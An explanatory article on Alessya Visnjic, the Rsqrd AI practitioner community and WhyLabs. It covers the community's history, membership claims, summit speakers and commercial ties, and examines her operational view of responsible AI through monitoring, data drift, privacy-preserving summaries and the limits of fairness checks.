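# Alessya Visnjic and the Rsqrd AI community

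## How Rsqrd AI began, grew and was run

Rsqrd AI, short for "Robust and Responsible AI", is a community of data scientists and engineers who build and run machine-learning systems inside companies. Alessya Visnjic, a former Amazon engineer, started it in Seattle in 2019. That year she also co-founded WhyLabs, whose software monitored other companies' machine-learning systems, and she led both the community and the company. Members met for talks, at first in person and later online, and kept in touch through Slack. According to WhyLabs' *Opening Remarks With Alessya Visnjic*, a web page from early 2023, the community focused on AI systems that "maintain their integrity" and on "keeping AI builders accountable for the impact". Nearly everything on record about the community comes from Visnjic or WhyLabs.

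Members shared problems that arise once a machine-learning model is in production, meaning that it is in live use and its predictions affect customers or operations. Such a model learns patterns from past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as how many units of a product a shop will sell next week. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the practice of deploying, running and maintaining models in production. A robust model keeps working as intended when its data or surroundings change. One such change is data drift, a shift over time in the distribution of the data a model receives. If shoppers start to buy differently from those in the training data, a sales forecast can go wrong even though nobody has changed the code. The ground truth, the actual outcome against which an operator could check a prediction, often arrives much later, so a failing model can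 appear to work for some time.

### From Amazon to the roof of AI2

Visnjic described her career in August 2021 on Datacast, James Le's podcast for people who work with data. She joined Amazon in 2008, straight after a degree in applied mathematics at the University of Washington. Amazon was then trying to update its retail website daily instead of weekly or monthly, and she built tools that tested new code automatically and traced slow-loading pages to the change responsible. In the summer of 2013 she moved to Berlin to join the machine-learning centre that Amazon was setting up there. She was its only technical program manager, and her job was to connect the researchers with the business units that were supposed to use their work. She also launched a forecasting platform and carried a pager in case it failed at night.

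In 2015 Visnjic helped to start an internal machine-learning platform at Amazon, the part of her career there that bears most directly on the community. Her organisation had six sub-teams in different parts of the world, each with its own way of building, deploying and monitoring models. Visnjic and her colleagues surveyed the teams, saw how much effort they were duplicating, and set out to build one set of tools for everybody. Persuading people to switch was harder than she had expected. Teams kept the tools they had built, though these were painful to maintain, until the platform offered them quicker access to Amazon's scattered and closely guarded data. The data scientists she later met in Seattle were in much the same position as these teams, solving the same operational problem separately, but they worked for different employers.

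She worked at Amazon for eight years, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The figure is nine years in Datacast and in the biography that accompanied Visnjic (2022), a talk in the *Algo Hour* series from the clothing company Stitch Fix.

After Amazon she became chief technology officer (CTO) in residence at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a research institute in Seattle. The job involved judging which research ideas could become products. She prototyped tools for explaining models' predictions, checking them for bias and monitoring them, as well as less related ideas such as noise-cancelling hearing aids. She also talked to many data scientists about what they needed.

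Rsqrd AI came out of those conversations. Visnjic told Datacast that data scientists she had coffee with kept saying they had no community or network and wished they could spend time with people who had the same problems. Their teams tended to be very small, and they felt cut off. So she started to bring them together, with speakers from the University of Washington and guests visiting Seattle. The early meetings took place on the roof of AI2. The location helped because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook all had headquarters or large offices in the area, which in her view gave Seattle a richer supply of machine-learning practitioners than any other city she had explored.

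WhyLabs gives a similar account but makes a larger claim. It says that in 2019 terms such as "MLOps" and "ML engineer" were not yet part of the vocabulary, and that people who deployed and maintained AI at companies lacked communities of their own. The company had an interest in presenting the field as empty. But Visnjic's own report of what people told her is enough to support the narrower claim that those she met did not know where to find their peers, and this explains well enough why they came.

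### A community and a company

WhyLabs also grew out of these conversations. Practitioners at many organisations described problems that Visnjic recognised from Amazon, and they kept asking why a model was not making the predictions its owners expected. She took this question to Andy Dang and Sam Gracie, who had built the Amazon platform with her, and in 2019 they spun WhyLabs out of AI2. GeekWire names a fourth co-founder, Maria Karaivanova, a former executive at the internet company Cloudflare who had also worked at the Seattle venture firm Madrona.

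WhyLabs sold observability software. Visnjic calls a system observable if a person can work out its state and health from its outputs. The software collected statistics about the data going into a model and the predictions coming out, and stored them by batch or by hour. It then searched these statistics for anomalies and alerted the people in charge, who could check what a particular input had looked like the day or week before without rerunning the whole system. By her account, she and her colleagues had talked to more than 150 data science teams and learned that many of them wanted such tools but were deterred by their employers' approval process for software that touches confidential data. WhyLabs therefore built whylogs, an open-source library that computes the statistics where the data is already stored, so that only the summaries are sent to WhyLabs.

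Defy, a venture firm, dates its partnership with Visnjic to February 2020 on its profile page, *Alessya Visnjic*. In November 2021 WhyLabs announced a $10 million funding round led by Defy and AI Fund, the firm of the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng. GeekWire, citing the data provider PitchBook, puts the company's value after that round at $37 million, and lists Madrona, Ascend and Jeff Bezos's investment firm among the other backers.

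Visnjic very probably appears in some material from this period as Alessya Labzhinova. In 2020 the podcast publisher TWIML ran a panel discussion on explaining models' predictions that included an Alessya Labzhinova, the head of a "stealth startup" and a former CTO in residence at AI2. TWIML's *Alessya Labzhinova* lists her at WhyLabs. These jobs closely match Visnjic's, although neither page mentions a change of name.

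Visnjic also told Datacast that the practitioners she had interviewed at AI2 "would eventually become part of the Rsqrd AI community". The people on the roof were therefore both her peers and the kind of people to whom WhyLabs hoped to sell. By her account, they had asked for the company of peers before she had a product to offer them, so the community was not necessarily a sales device. But it was closely connected to WhyLabs from the start, and became more so over time.

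### How the meetings worked

One of Visnjic's two rules for running a community was that its members should have something very concrete in common. For Rsqrd AI, she gathered machine-learning engineers and data scientists who worked at established companies. They faced many of the same challenges, so topics for meetings were easy to find.

Her other rule was that every event needs an organised part and an unorganised part. A speaker gives a talk and takes questions, and then people have an extra hour to mingle and make friends. The free hour is important given how the community started, because somebody who works in a team of two can watch a talk alone but can use the hour to meet people who recently had the same failure. Visnjic told Datacast that any community that does these two things well is "destined to be successful", though that is a broad claim to base on a single case.

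By August 2021 the meetings had moved online and drew attendees from all over the world. An hour of mingling is harder to move online than a talk, and the nearest substitute was probably the Slack workspace, where members could keep talking between events.

GetLatka's *Alessya Visnjic*, a business-database profile in her own words, mentions monthly events with talks from industry experts and practitioners. There were also live chats in which a host interviewed a guest while members listened. WhyLabs put the recordings on YouTube and by the end of 2022 was presenting them as a podcast. In January 2023 the community held its first summit, a half-day online event.

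WhyLabs also published a newsletter from March 2022, and the company's influence is easiest to see there. In the first issue of the *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter* (2022), WhyLabs promised a quarterly roundup of MLOps news, and Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists six issues up to 10 July 2023. Each issue whose contents are known recommended articles and open-source tools from outside the company, so it could be useful even to readers with no interest in buying anything. Each also had a section on new WhyLabs products, and at least four of the six issues listed events with a note that someone from WhyLabs would be speaking or attending. In the second issue, WhyLabs listed its invitation to join the community among its "latest releases", below an item on support for monitoring data streams.

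The community's Seattle group on Meetup, a website for organising local events, also carried notices for WhyLabs workshops. One workshop, *Intro to LLM Monitoring in Production with LangKit & WhyLabs*, taught people to use a WhyLabs tool for monitoring large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Participants needed a free WhyLabs account. The notice ended with an invitation to the "WhyLabs + Robust & Responsible AI community Slack", a shared workspace where people could meet the community, learn about WhyLabs or get support with a project. The community's name was also changing. In March 2023 the newsletter's standing invitation switched from "Rsqrd" to "R2AI".

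### How many members

WhyLabs says that the community grew from 200 to over 600 members in its first year and had passed 1,600 by early 2023, roughly two and a half years later.

Visnjic's *Algo Hour* biography of September 2022 describes a global community of "1,000+" practitioners, and an undated biography at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, uses the same figure. In July 2023, some months after the claim of 1,600, WhyLabs' *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter* (2023) still invited readers to join "1,000+ AI practitioners" on Slack. The two figures are compatible, and "1,000+" was probably a stock phrase that nobody updated. Alternatively, the higher figure may have included people who were not on Slack, such as newsletter subscribers. WhyLabs did not explain how it counted.

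These are all the organisers' own numbers, and none measures participation, such as how many of the 1,600 ever came to a talk or returned for a second. In the newsletters, joining the community means joining the Slack workspace, which takes a minute and requires no commitment. Since WhyLabs shared that workspace, a count of its users would also include people who joined only for help with the company's software. The figures are still decent evidence that the community reached well beyond the Seattle circle that met on a roof.

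### The end of WhyLabs

On 23 January 2025, WhyLabs released its platform's code for free under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it, and told existing customers that the hosted version would remain available until 9 March (WhyLabs, 2025). The team would not accept outside contributions or feature requests, and could not promise to fix bugs.

The reason emerged some months later, when Boyce (2025) reported on 26 May, in *Apple reports deals with TrueMeeting, WhyLabs to EU regulators*, that Apple had told the European Commission of a deal to hire WhyLabs employees. The Digital Markets Act, a European Union law, requires the largest technology platforms to disclose such deals. GeekWire reported the story in early June based on other clues, including a line on AI Fund's website saying that WhyLabs "was acquired in 2025". By 5 June, MacDailyNews had quoted GeekWire's report in *Apple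 appears to have acquired WhyLabs, a Jeff Bezos-backed AI security startup* (2025). In a later article, GeekWire reported that the founders' LinkedIn profiles listed them at Apple, Visnjic as an engineering leader, Dang as a principal engineer, Gracie as a principal designer and Karaivanova as a product leader. Neither Apple nor WhyLabs answered GeekWire's questions.

The Commission's entry, as quoted by GeekWire, says Apple received "the right to make employment offers to and hire certain Americas-based employees" and a permanent, worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use WhyLabs' intellectual property. A non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep its property and license it to others, which fits with WhyLabs giving its code to the public at the same time. On this description, Apple hired people from WhyLabs and licensed their work but did not buy the company, although GeekWire calls the deal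 an acquisition.

The entry is dated 24 January, one day after the open-source release. GeekWire noted that the Commission usually publishes such deals at least four months after being notified, and concluded that this one came together in 2024. That may be true, since deals take time to negotiate, but the dates do not establish it. Boyce's report appeared almost exactly four months after 24 January, which is consistent with Apple having notified the Commission that day.

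GeekWire's articles on the deal don't mention Rsqrd AI, and the community seems to have gone quiet well before it. The July 2023 newsletter is the last on Plushcap's list. WhyLabs' *The Robust & Responsible AI Summit* invited people to sign up for a second summit in 2024, but there is no sign that it took place. The latest dated trace of the community is Tech Jobs for Good's *Decode, Detect, Diagnose LLMs*, a notice for a WhyLabs online event on 13 February 2024. The notice still directed readers to the shared Slack. AI Data & Analytics Network's *Alessya Visnjic* lists Visnjic on the programme for a panel about responsible AI in October 2024. No public statement by her from 2025 or 2026 was found.

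## Responsible AI as engineering and operations

Visnjic treats responsible AI as a matter of how engineers build and run software. She explained this view most fully in *Observable, Robust, and Responsible AI with Alessya Visnjic*, an August 2021 Datacast interview that also covered her career. Le published the interview as edited highlights, so some of the wording may be his. Visnjic did not present her view as a formal argument, but its steps are easy to put together.

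Visnjic says that any line of software can spoil a customer's experience once other people use it, and that plenty of software can put lives at risk. Whoever deploys it is therefore responsible for its effects, though an engineer can easily come to see the job as just writing code that meets a specification, deploying it and starting again. She thinks Amazon's culture already had names for this responsibility in "customer obsession", which puts customers at the centre of every decision, and "operational excellence", which is roughly the habit of running systems well. She calls these two principles "just synonyms of responsible AI, human-centric AI, robust AI". If she is right, a team acts responsibly through ordinary operational work, by testing the system, logging what it does, watching for trouble and repairing what breaks.

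### From slow pages to wrong forecasts

The view comes from her years at Amazon, beginning with her work on slow pages, some of which took more than a minute to load in 2008. Her tools timed each component of a page and identified those that had become slower, so an engineer could reverse or fix the change that caused the slowdown.

Visnjic was later on call for a forecasting platform that served a quarter of Amazon's global retail business, and she spent evenings, weekends and the occasional holiday debugging. She was surprised by how many machine-learning applications went wrong during holidays, when consumers behave differently.

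A bad forecast is harder to deal with than a slow page. A timer shows at once that a page is slow, but nobody can check a forecast until the sales figures come in, and after data drift there may be no faulty code to reverse. In both cases, though, everybody involved agrees on what failure is, because nobody at a shop wants slow pages or a warehouse full of goods that will not sell.

### The monitoring loop

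According to Datacast's running order, at about the 42nd minute Visnjic discussed what makes an AI solution robust and responsible. The corresponding written highlights list three requirements, which are very probably her answer: the system must be observable, its operators must continuously check the quality of incoming data, and they must keep everyone with a stake in the system informed about how it behaves. Plushcap's summary of her launch post, *Introducing WhyLabs, a Leap Forward in AI Reliability*, lists the same three as functions that any AI operations product needs. Her account of responsible AI was therefore also, more or less, a description of what WhyLabs sold. This is a reason to treat it with some caution, although she had done this kind of work for years before she had a product.

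The daily practice is a loop that begins with largely automatic monitoring. Software compares the latest statistics on the model's inputs and predictions with a baseline, such as the training data or the previous month, and alerts a person to any anomaly. That person looks for the cause and repairs it. WhyLabs' software could send its alerts to the same paging services that engineers already used for crashed servers.

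The main reason to monitor a model's data instead of simply counting its mistakes is that ground truth can arrive late. In a post that Plushcap attributes to Visnjic, WhyLabs (2021) argued that by the time performance monitoring detects a decline, customers have already been harmed. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn which borrowers will default, but it can detect a sudden change in loan applications the same day.

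A quick repair can hide a problem without fixing its cause. WhyLabs' *How Observability Uncovers the Effects of ML Technical Debt* (March 2022), by Visnjic and her colleague Bernease Herman, gives a hypothetical example. A company's website that used to ask for nine-digit US postal codes starts asking new customers for five digits. The model receives values that were not in its training data, and the data pipeline may start to read them as numbers instead of text. Predictions for all new customers get worse. A team that monitors only predictions might notice this and retrain the model, which would help for a while but leave the fault in place. If the team has also recorded the data before and after each processing step, it can trace the problem to the website form. BigDATAwire's *WhyLabs Goes In Search of AI Observability* (2022) reports that a change from five digits to nine made one WhyLabs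 customer's system inoperable.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Visnjic's own, shows what an anomaly detector does. Suppose that a lender's model uses applicants' income, and the lender sorts incomes into three bins. At launch 50% of applicants fell into the low bin, 30% into the middle and 20% into the high one. This month the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. One common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI), which adds up one term for each bin:

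PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The low bin contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.10. The middle bin has not changed, so it contributes nothing. The high bin contributes (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.14. The total is about 0.24, so an alarm set at 0.2 fires.

The number measures how far the distribution has moved, but not the cause. An advertising campaign may have brought in wealthier applicants, in which case the model may be fine. Or another team may have started recording household income instead of personal income, and the model is now producing wrong results for thousands of people. Either change would give the same 0.24, and an alarm set at 0.25 would have missed both. Choosing a threshold therefore means judging how much unexplained change the lender will accept.

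Visnjic's third point is that subject experts, as well as engineers, need to know how a machine-learning system is behaving, because it automates decisions that those experts used to make. When a model makes thousands of predictions a minute, the team has to work out which groups of users a change affects, and then ask people who know the field whether they would expect that effect. An experienced loan officer might immediately recognise the result of the campaign in a chart, while an engineer might miss it.

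By 2024 Visnjic thought that monitoring and alerts were no longer enough. In *AI Observability is Dead, Long Live AI Observability!* (2024), a WhyLabs product announcement, she argued that five minutes is too long for a chatbot's operator to wait to learn that somebody has bypassed its safeguards. The new WhyLabs product checked prompts and responses in real time and could steer the application away from harmful ones. The abstract for her keynote that year, *Towards Robust and Responsible AI*, published in *2024 Speaker Bios & Abstracts* (2024), describes the key challenge as the ability to run AI applications with "transparency and control". Control was the newer aim, and it requires some human judgments to be made earlier, because people must decide what counts as harmful before software can step in within a fraction of a second.

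### Keeping statistics instead of raw data

Monitoring could create a privacy problem, since the obvious way to check a model's past inputs is to keep a copy of them all. The whylogs library avoids this by keeping only summaries. It reads the data once and builds a sketch, a compact approximation of the data's distribution. Sketches can be merged, so a company can combine hourly summaries into a weekly one, or summaries from a hundred machines into one for the whole system, without going back to the records. Andy Dang, Visnjic's co-founder, told BigDATAwire that he finds storing a copy of customers' data wrong "at the philosophical level."

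Andrew Ng, whose fund had invested in WhyLabs, describes how this would work in a hospital in *AI, Privacy, and the Cloud*. A model there uses health records to make predictions about patients. Software on the hospital's own server summarises measurements such as body temperature and blood count across many patients, and sends the summaries, but no patient records, to the monitoring company. If the hospital starts to record temperature in a new field and leaves the old one empty, the share of missing values jumps and the hospital gets an alert.

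Sending summary statistics exposes far less than sending records would, but the statistics can still contain confidential information, although Visnjic told Datacast that they contain none. The highest temperature in a summary is one patient's temperature, and an average over two or three patients reveals a good deal about each of them. Ng concedes that complete privacy may not be possible for some tasks.

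Summaries can also make fairness harder to check, because they only cover the questions somebody had in mind when setting them up. If a lender logs incomes and approvals for all applicants together, nobody can later tell from those logs how often it approved women. The lender would have to define the groups in advance or go back to its raw records. Dividing applicants into smaller groups also weakens the protection that summaries give them.

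### What teams monitor in practice

The best recent evidence on how far companies follow this approach is *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The sample is small, and it probably leans towards people who already care about monitoring because the researchers recruited partly through online MLOps communities.

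The first half of Visnjic's loop was common. All the teams collected metrics along their pipelines, and in six of the seven sessions they tracked the distribution of the model's predictions. Finding causes was much harder. In five sessions practitioners had no systematic map of how data flowed through their systems and had to trace faults by hand. One team spent about two weeks tracking down a configuration change. Another found after a few months that a filter had been dropping a quarter of its data. Alerts could also create more work than they saved, because many changes in the data are harmless. One team therefore acted only when several signals changed together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in predictions.

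The study gives considerable support to Visnjic's point about subject experts. In five sessions, knowledge of what the model should do was mostly in people's heads, and teams learned of errors when somebody complained. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said. But consulting more people did not always produce an answer. Leest and colleagues found that data scientists judged correctness by whether predictions matched the true frequencies in the population, while business staff judged it by whether the system triggered the number of actions the organisation wanted.

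Official guidance is also unfinished. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after deployment. The resulting report (NIST, 2026) mostly lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance on methods. Seven years after Visnjic started WhyLabs, the operational work she recommended is widely accepted as necessary but is not yet routine in companies.

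### A lending model that never drifts

Even perfect monitoring of this kind can miss a gap between groups that has existed since launch. Suppose the invented lender's model has always approved 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another. If the two groups apply in equal numbers, the overall approval rate is 45% every month. Applicants' incomes do not change either. Because the monitoring software compares current data with a baseline that already contains the gap, the stability index stays at zero and no alarm fires.

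WhyLabs' *Achieving Ethical AI with Model Performance Tracing and ML Explainability* (2023), by Visnjic's colleague Natalia Skaczkowska-Drabczyk, recommends monitoring each group separately. Users of the WhyLabs platform could divide their data into segments and compare the results. They could also see which inputs contributed most to the predictions. The post gives the example of a mortgage model, which should not take an applicant's gender into account.

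This reply is good but incomplete. The comparison between groups is essential, because an alarm that compares each group only with its own past would not fire if one group stayed at 60% and the other at 30%. Asking for segments is also realistic, since teams in four of Leest and colleagues' seven sessions already tracked metrics by subgroup. However, they mostly used business categories, such as country or type of customer, and did so to explain shifts in the data. A company that divides its customers by country has the tools to check for discrimination, but it still has to decide to use them for that.

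If the lender does look, WhyLabs suggests asking next whether the model makes more errors for one group than for another. This is hard to answer in lending, because the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Leest and colleagues found the same problem in other forms. Some teams got around it by ignoring the model's advice in a small share of cases, but others could not because of regulation or the risk to the business. For a lender, this would mean approving some applicants the model recommends rejecting and seeing whether they repay.

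Checking which inputs drive the predictions does not rule out bias either. A model that is not given an applicant's gender or ethnicity can still use postcode and work history, which may carry much of the same information.

Even complete data would not settle whether the model is fair. Suppose the lower approval rate follows entirely from lower incomes, and the incomes are lower because of past discrimination. One person will say that the model measures ability to repay and treats everyone by the same rule. Another will say that the lender is extending an old injustice and should change the rule. They can agree on every figure on the dashboard and still disagree about fairness. WhyLabs lists "Is my model fair with respect to different user groups?" among the questions that its customers would be able to answer. The data would show them only how the model's results differ between groups, which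 people need to know before they can argue about fairness.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make this objection more generally in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that computer scientists who work on fair machine learning tend to isolate the model from the social setting in which people use it, and they describe five "traps" that follow. The paper does not address Visnjic or WhyLabs. One trap is to define the system too narrowly, for example by leaving out the officials who act on a model's scores. Another is to suppose that a mathematical definition can capture fairness, which depends on context and procedure and which people contest. A third is to overlook that the best solution may not involve technology.

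Visnjic's approach handles the first of these fairly well, because she wants operators to look well beyond the model by following its effects on particular groups of users and bringing in people who know the field. It helps less with the other two. Subject experts can say whether a result is what they expected, but the lender's experts may have expected a gap because they have seen one for their whole careers.

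The lending case also undermines the claim that customer obsession and responsible AI are synonyms. A rejected applicant is hardly a customer, and a company devoted to its customers might serve the people it approves well while treating those it rejects unfairly. WhyLabs' case for caring about ethics was also partly commercial. Skaczkowska-Drabczyk quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that describes neglecting ethics as "a threat to the bottom line". That threat gives a company a reason to care when the people it harms can sue, complain publicly or take their business elsewhere. The reason is much weaker when they cannot, as with an applicant who never learns that the model treats her group differently.

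The operational work is still needed, because a lender that keeps no records by group cannot discover or correct the gap. Visnjic is right that good intentions are of little use to a team that does not know what its model is doing. But her examples from Amazon all concern how to better run systems that somebody wanted to keep running, whereas the right decision for the lending model might be to switch it off. Somebody other than the on-call engineer would probably have to make that decision, and Visnjic does not say who in the interview.

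## Who spoke at Rsqrd AI and about what

Almost no information is available about Rsqrd AI's talks from 2019 to 2021. Visnjic invited university speakers and visitors, but the Datacast highlights do not name them, and no titles or dates have turned up elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the events included people from outside engineering, such as lawyers, philosophers, regulators or people denied loans because of a model's output.

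The record for 2022 is only slightly more detailed. In the December issue of its *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter* (2022), WhyLabs described that year's podcasts as interviews with "engineers, scientists, and product managers", again without naming them. Nearly all the sessions with a known speaker and subject date from 2023.

### The summit of January 2023

The best-documented event is the summit of 26 January 2023. In *The Robust & Responsible AI Summit*, WhyLabs reports an audience of "nearly 900 technical leaders and practitioners" but does not say whether it counted registrants or viewers. The programme had seven items and eleven speakers, two of them from WhyLabs.

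After her opening remarks, Visnjic interviewed Andrew Ng about data-centric AI, which means improving a system mainly through its data instead of its model. Suppose a factory wants a model to find scratches on phone cases, but one inspector labelled faint marks in the training photographs as scratches while another ignored them. A larger model would still learn from contradictory examples. A data-centric team would get the inspectors to agree on a rule, relabel the photographs and retrain the same model.

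*Data-Centric AI*, WhyLabs' short summary of the conversation, gives Ng's view that such practices help people build and deploy systems much faster. When Visnjic asked what excited him, he picked observability and said that many people "underestimate the importance of the post-deployment monitoring". He had made a similar point in late 2022 in *AI, Privacy, and the Cloud*, where he wrote that teams who do not monitor their deployed models may run poor ones for weeks or months before noticing. Relabelling improves a model's training data, and monitoring complements it by covering the data the model receives after deployment.

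Alicia Bargar, a senior data developer at the e-commerce company Shopify, spoke on "The Role of Feature Stores in Data Quality Assurance". A feature is an input to a model, such as the number of orders a customer placed in the past 30 days. A feature store is a shared collection of features that a company defines once and every team uses for both training and live models. Without one, two teams might calculate the same feature differently, for example if only one of them counts cancelled orders, and their models would receive different numbers under the same name. The same mismatch can occur within one project, between the code that prepares the training data and the code that feeds the live model. A feature store gives the company one place to check for errors, but an error it misses there will reach every model that uses the feature.

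Daniel Stahl, head of data and analytic platforms at Regions Bank, spoke on "Operationalizing Machine Learning at a Large Financial Institution". Banks had more outside oversight of their models than most of the other speakers' employers. Since 2011, guidance from US regulators had called for people independent of a model's developers to check it. A bank's data scientists therefore had to satisfy colleagues who reviewed their models, which is one practical form of the accountability in the community's name. It is not clear from the talk's title whether Stahl discussed this.

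The other two company talks were about language models, when ChatGPT was two months old. Maya Wilson, director of data science at the email-marketing service Intuit Mailchimp, discussed "Creating a Positive User Experience with GPT3". GPT-3 was an earlier text-generating model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Generated text is harder to check than a sales forecast, which can later be compared with actual sales. A company has to rely on other signs, such as whether users keep the text or rewrite it.

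Rolland He and Linge Lass, from the employer-review site Glassdoor, spoke on "Productionizing Large Language Models". A large language model uses far more computation per response than a typical forecasting model, so a team that deploys one has to consider delays and cost as well as quality.

The programme also had a panel on AI trends in 2023. The panellists were Greg Coquillo of Amazon, Sarah Floris of Dutch Engineer, Joe Reis of the consultancy Ternary Data, and Bernease Herman of WhyLabs.

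### Interviews with toolmakers

WhyLabs advertised two interviews with people from other software companies as part of Rsqrd AI. For one of them, Jason Koo, a developer advocate at the database company Neo4j, was due to join the community's podcast on 12 January 2023 to explain why graph query languages matter. A graph database stores the links between records as well as the records themselves. A bank might use one to look for accounts that share a phone number with an account that shares an address with a known fraudster. A graph query describes that chain directly, whereas in an ordinary database of tables each step usually requires matching one table against another, and queries for long chains become slow and awkward to write.

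WhyLabs' *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter* (2023) lists a live chat on 9 August 2023 with Jacob Marks, a machine-learning engineer at Voxel51, about combining language models with computer vision. Voxel51 makes software for examining collections of images. With such a combination, a person could, for example, type "blurred pictures of cyclists at night" and have a language model turn the request into a search.

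The third guest was Chaoyu Yang, founder and chief executive of BentoML, whose open-source software helps teams deploy models. Turning a model that works on a data scientist's laptop into a service involves packaging it with the right versions of the software it depends on, giving other programs a way to send it data, and making sure it can handle many requests at once. BentoML's software automates much of this work. The conversation was probably a Rsqrd AI event, because WhyLabs called it a "live interview", which matches the format of the community's live chats, although its description did not mention Rsqrd AI.

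### The topics by theme

Nine sessions have a known subject, counting Yang's interview but not Visnjic's opening remarks. The table lists each session under one theme, based mostly on its title.

| Theme | Sessions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Wilson; He and Lass; Marks | 3 |
| Data quality | Ng; Bargar | 2 |
| Deployment and operations | Stahl; Yang | 2 |
| Monitoring | None | 0 |
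| Explanation and fairness | None | 0 |
| Other | Koo on graph queries; the trends panel | 2 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The talk by He and Lass would fit equally well under deployment, and moving it there would leave three sessions under deployment and two under language models. But no session would reasonably fit under explanation and fairness.

The lack of sessions on monitoring at the summit is surprising, since WhyLabs, a monitoring company, runs the community. Ng did praise monitoring, and WhyLabs taught the subject separately, offering four workshops in March 2023 alone.

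The lack of a session on fairness at the summit also indicates what "responsible" meant at these events. WhyLabs was aware of the subject. Two months after the summit, in the March 2023 issue of its *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter*, the company promoted new features of its platform as a route to "fairness, accountability, and transparency".

All fourteen people in these sessions, counting Visnjic, worked in technical jobs or ran technology companies. None appears as an ethicist, a regulator or a representative of people affected by AI. Wilson's title comes closest to naming the people a system affects, by mentioning users. This fits Visnjic's view that responsible AI is another term for customer obsession, and both leave out people who are affected but aren't customers. Mailchimp's users, for example, are the businesses that send marketing emails, while the people who receive them have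 no say in how the text is written.

Titles are weak evidence of what people said. Stahl may have spent half his talk on regulators, and the panel may have argued about bias. The count also omits the 2022 podcasts and all the early talks. Still, organisers pick titles to tell people what an event is about, and anyone reading this summit's titles would have expected a day on how to run machine-learning systems well.

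### What the newsletters recommended

WhyLabs' newsletters suggest the same. Four of the six issues (March and December 2022, March and July 2023) list twelve entries in total under the heading "What MLOps experts are reading". Three of these are explicitly about responsible AI or its governance. One is a survey in which 84% of organisations treated responsible AI as a top management issue but only a quarter had a mature programme for it. Another is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which guides organisations on designing and using AI responsibly.

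The remaining entry, in the first issue of WhyLabs' *Robust & Responsible AI Newsletter* (2022), opens with the line "Responsible AI begins at the design phase!" It recommends a Stanford course by Chip Huyen, a writer and engineer, and lists three pieces of course material on deployment and monitoring as essential. They cover lessons from 150 models, how Stitch Fix deploys its models, and the design of machine-learning telemetry, the measurements a running system sends back to its operators. WhyLabs supplied the telemetry material.

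Many of the other choices were useful to anyone who ran a model. The first issue recommended a series by Shreya Shankar that sorts monitoring problems by whether an operator needs past data to detect them, and by whether they lie within one component of the system or between several. For example, an operator can spot a negative age without past data but needs earlier records to notice a rise in the average age.

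The same issue included Mandoline, a method from Stanford researchers for estimating a model's accuracy on new data before the ground truth arrives. The user first defines slices of the data that might matter. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a model recognises 95% of objects in daytime photographs and 70% in night-time ones. If 90% of the labelled test photographs were taken by day, its overall accuracy on them is:

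0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

If half of this month's photographs come from night-time, the operator can give the old results new weights to match:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Mandoline generalizes this calculation to many overlapping slices. The estimate can be wrong if the slices miss a relevant difference. For example, if the new photographs also come from a cheaper camera and nobody defined a slice for image quality, the true accuracy could be much lower than 82.5%. WhyLabs compared the method to the "segments" in its own product.

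By July 2023 the reading was entirely about language models. One item was about "model collapse", the deterioration that researchers found when they trained models on text generated by other models. Another reported that models trained to imitate ChatGPT look competitive at first but do badly on tasks their imitation data rarely covers. The last was a Stanford benchmark that tests language models across many uses and measures, including fairness and bias, which WhyLabs did not mention in its one-sentence description.

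### Commercial ties

WhyLabs ran the summit, its chief executive, Visnjic, interviewed Ng, the best-known guest, and one of its data scientists sat on the panel. Ng had a stake in WhyLabs through his AI Fund, which had co-led its November 2021 funding round. WhyLabs's announcement of the round quoted him as saying that its tools make it easy to "monitor ML deployments". The summit page, however, introduced him only as the founder of DeepLearning.AI, his education company. Ng had disclosed the investment in his 2022 letter, and he or Visnjic may have mentioned it during the interview, but someone who saw only the programme could easily have assumed that he had nothing to gain from praising monitoring.

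Glassdoor was a WhyLabs customer at some point. In an account published by WhyLabs, Glassdoor's team describes how it improved its data monitoring and reduced the delay from adding the monitoring software. The available listing has no date, so Glassdoor may have become a customer only after He and Lass spoke.

Airspace, a logistics company that handles urgent shipments, was using WhyLabs' software by November 2021. Its co-founder Ryan Rusnak said in the funding announcement that WhyLabs had been "instrumental" in expanding Airspace's AI operations. WhyLabs lists Airspace among the companies that provided speakers for the summit, but the published programme has no Airspace session. The speaker may have withdrawn, or WhyLabs may not have released the recording.

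Stitch Fix had ties to WhyLabs too. One of its managers said in the same announcement that the company was collaborating with WhyLabs on an open standard for data logging. Four months later WhyLabs recommended the material on Stitch Fix's deployment system to its newsletter readers, and in September 2022 Visnjic gave her talk in Stitch Fix's series. By contrast, WhyLabs does not present Intuit Mailchimp, Regions Bank or Shopify as customers in the funding announcement or in these four newsletters.

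Some of this overlap was almost inevitable, because the community and the company wanted the same people, and a customer can still give a good talk on language models. The greater worry is that these ties may have kept some views off the programme. A company that sells monitoring has little reason to invite someone who thinks monitoring is a poor answer to unfair decisions. It is unknown whether WhyLabs ever turned such a speaker away.

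WhyLabs made the summit recordings free to watch, so an engineer at a small firm could learn how Shopify or a large bank approached a problem. The community also covered other companies' tools. Only two of the eleven items in the open-source sections of the same four newsletters feature whylogs, WhyLabs' own library. ZenML and Flyte, which help teams build and run machine-learning pipelines, each appear twice, and BentoML had a newsletter item as well as Yang's interview.

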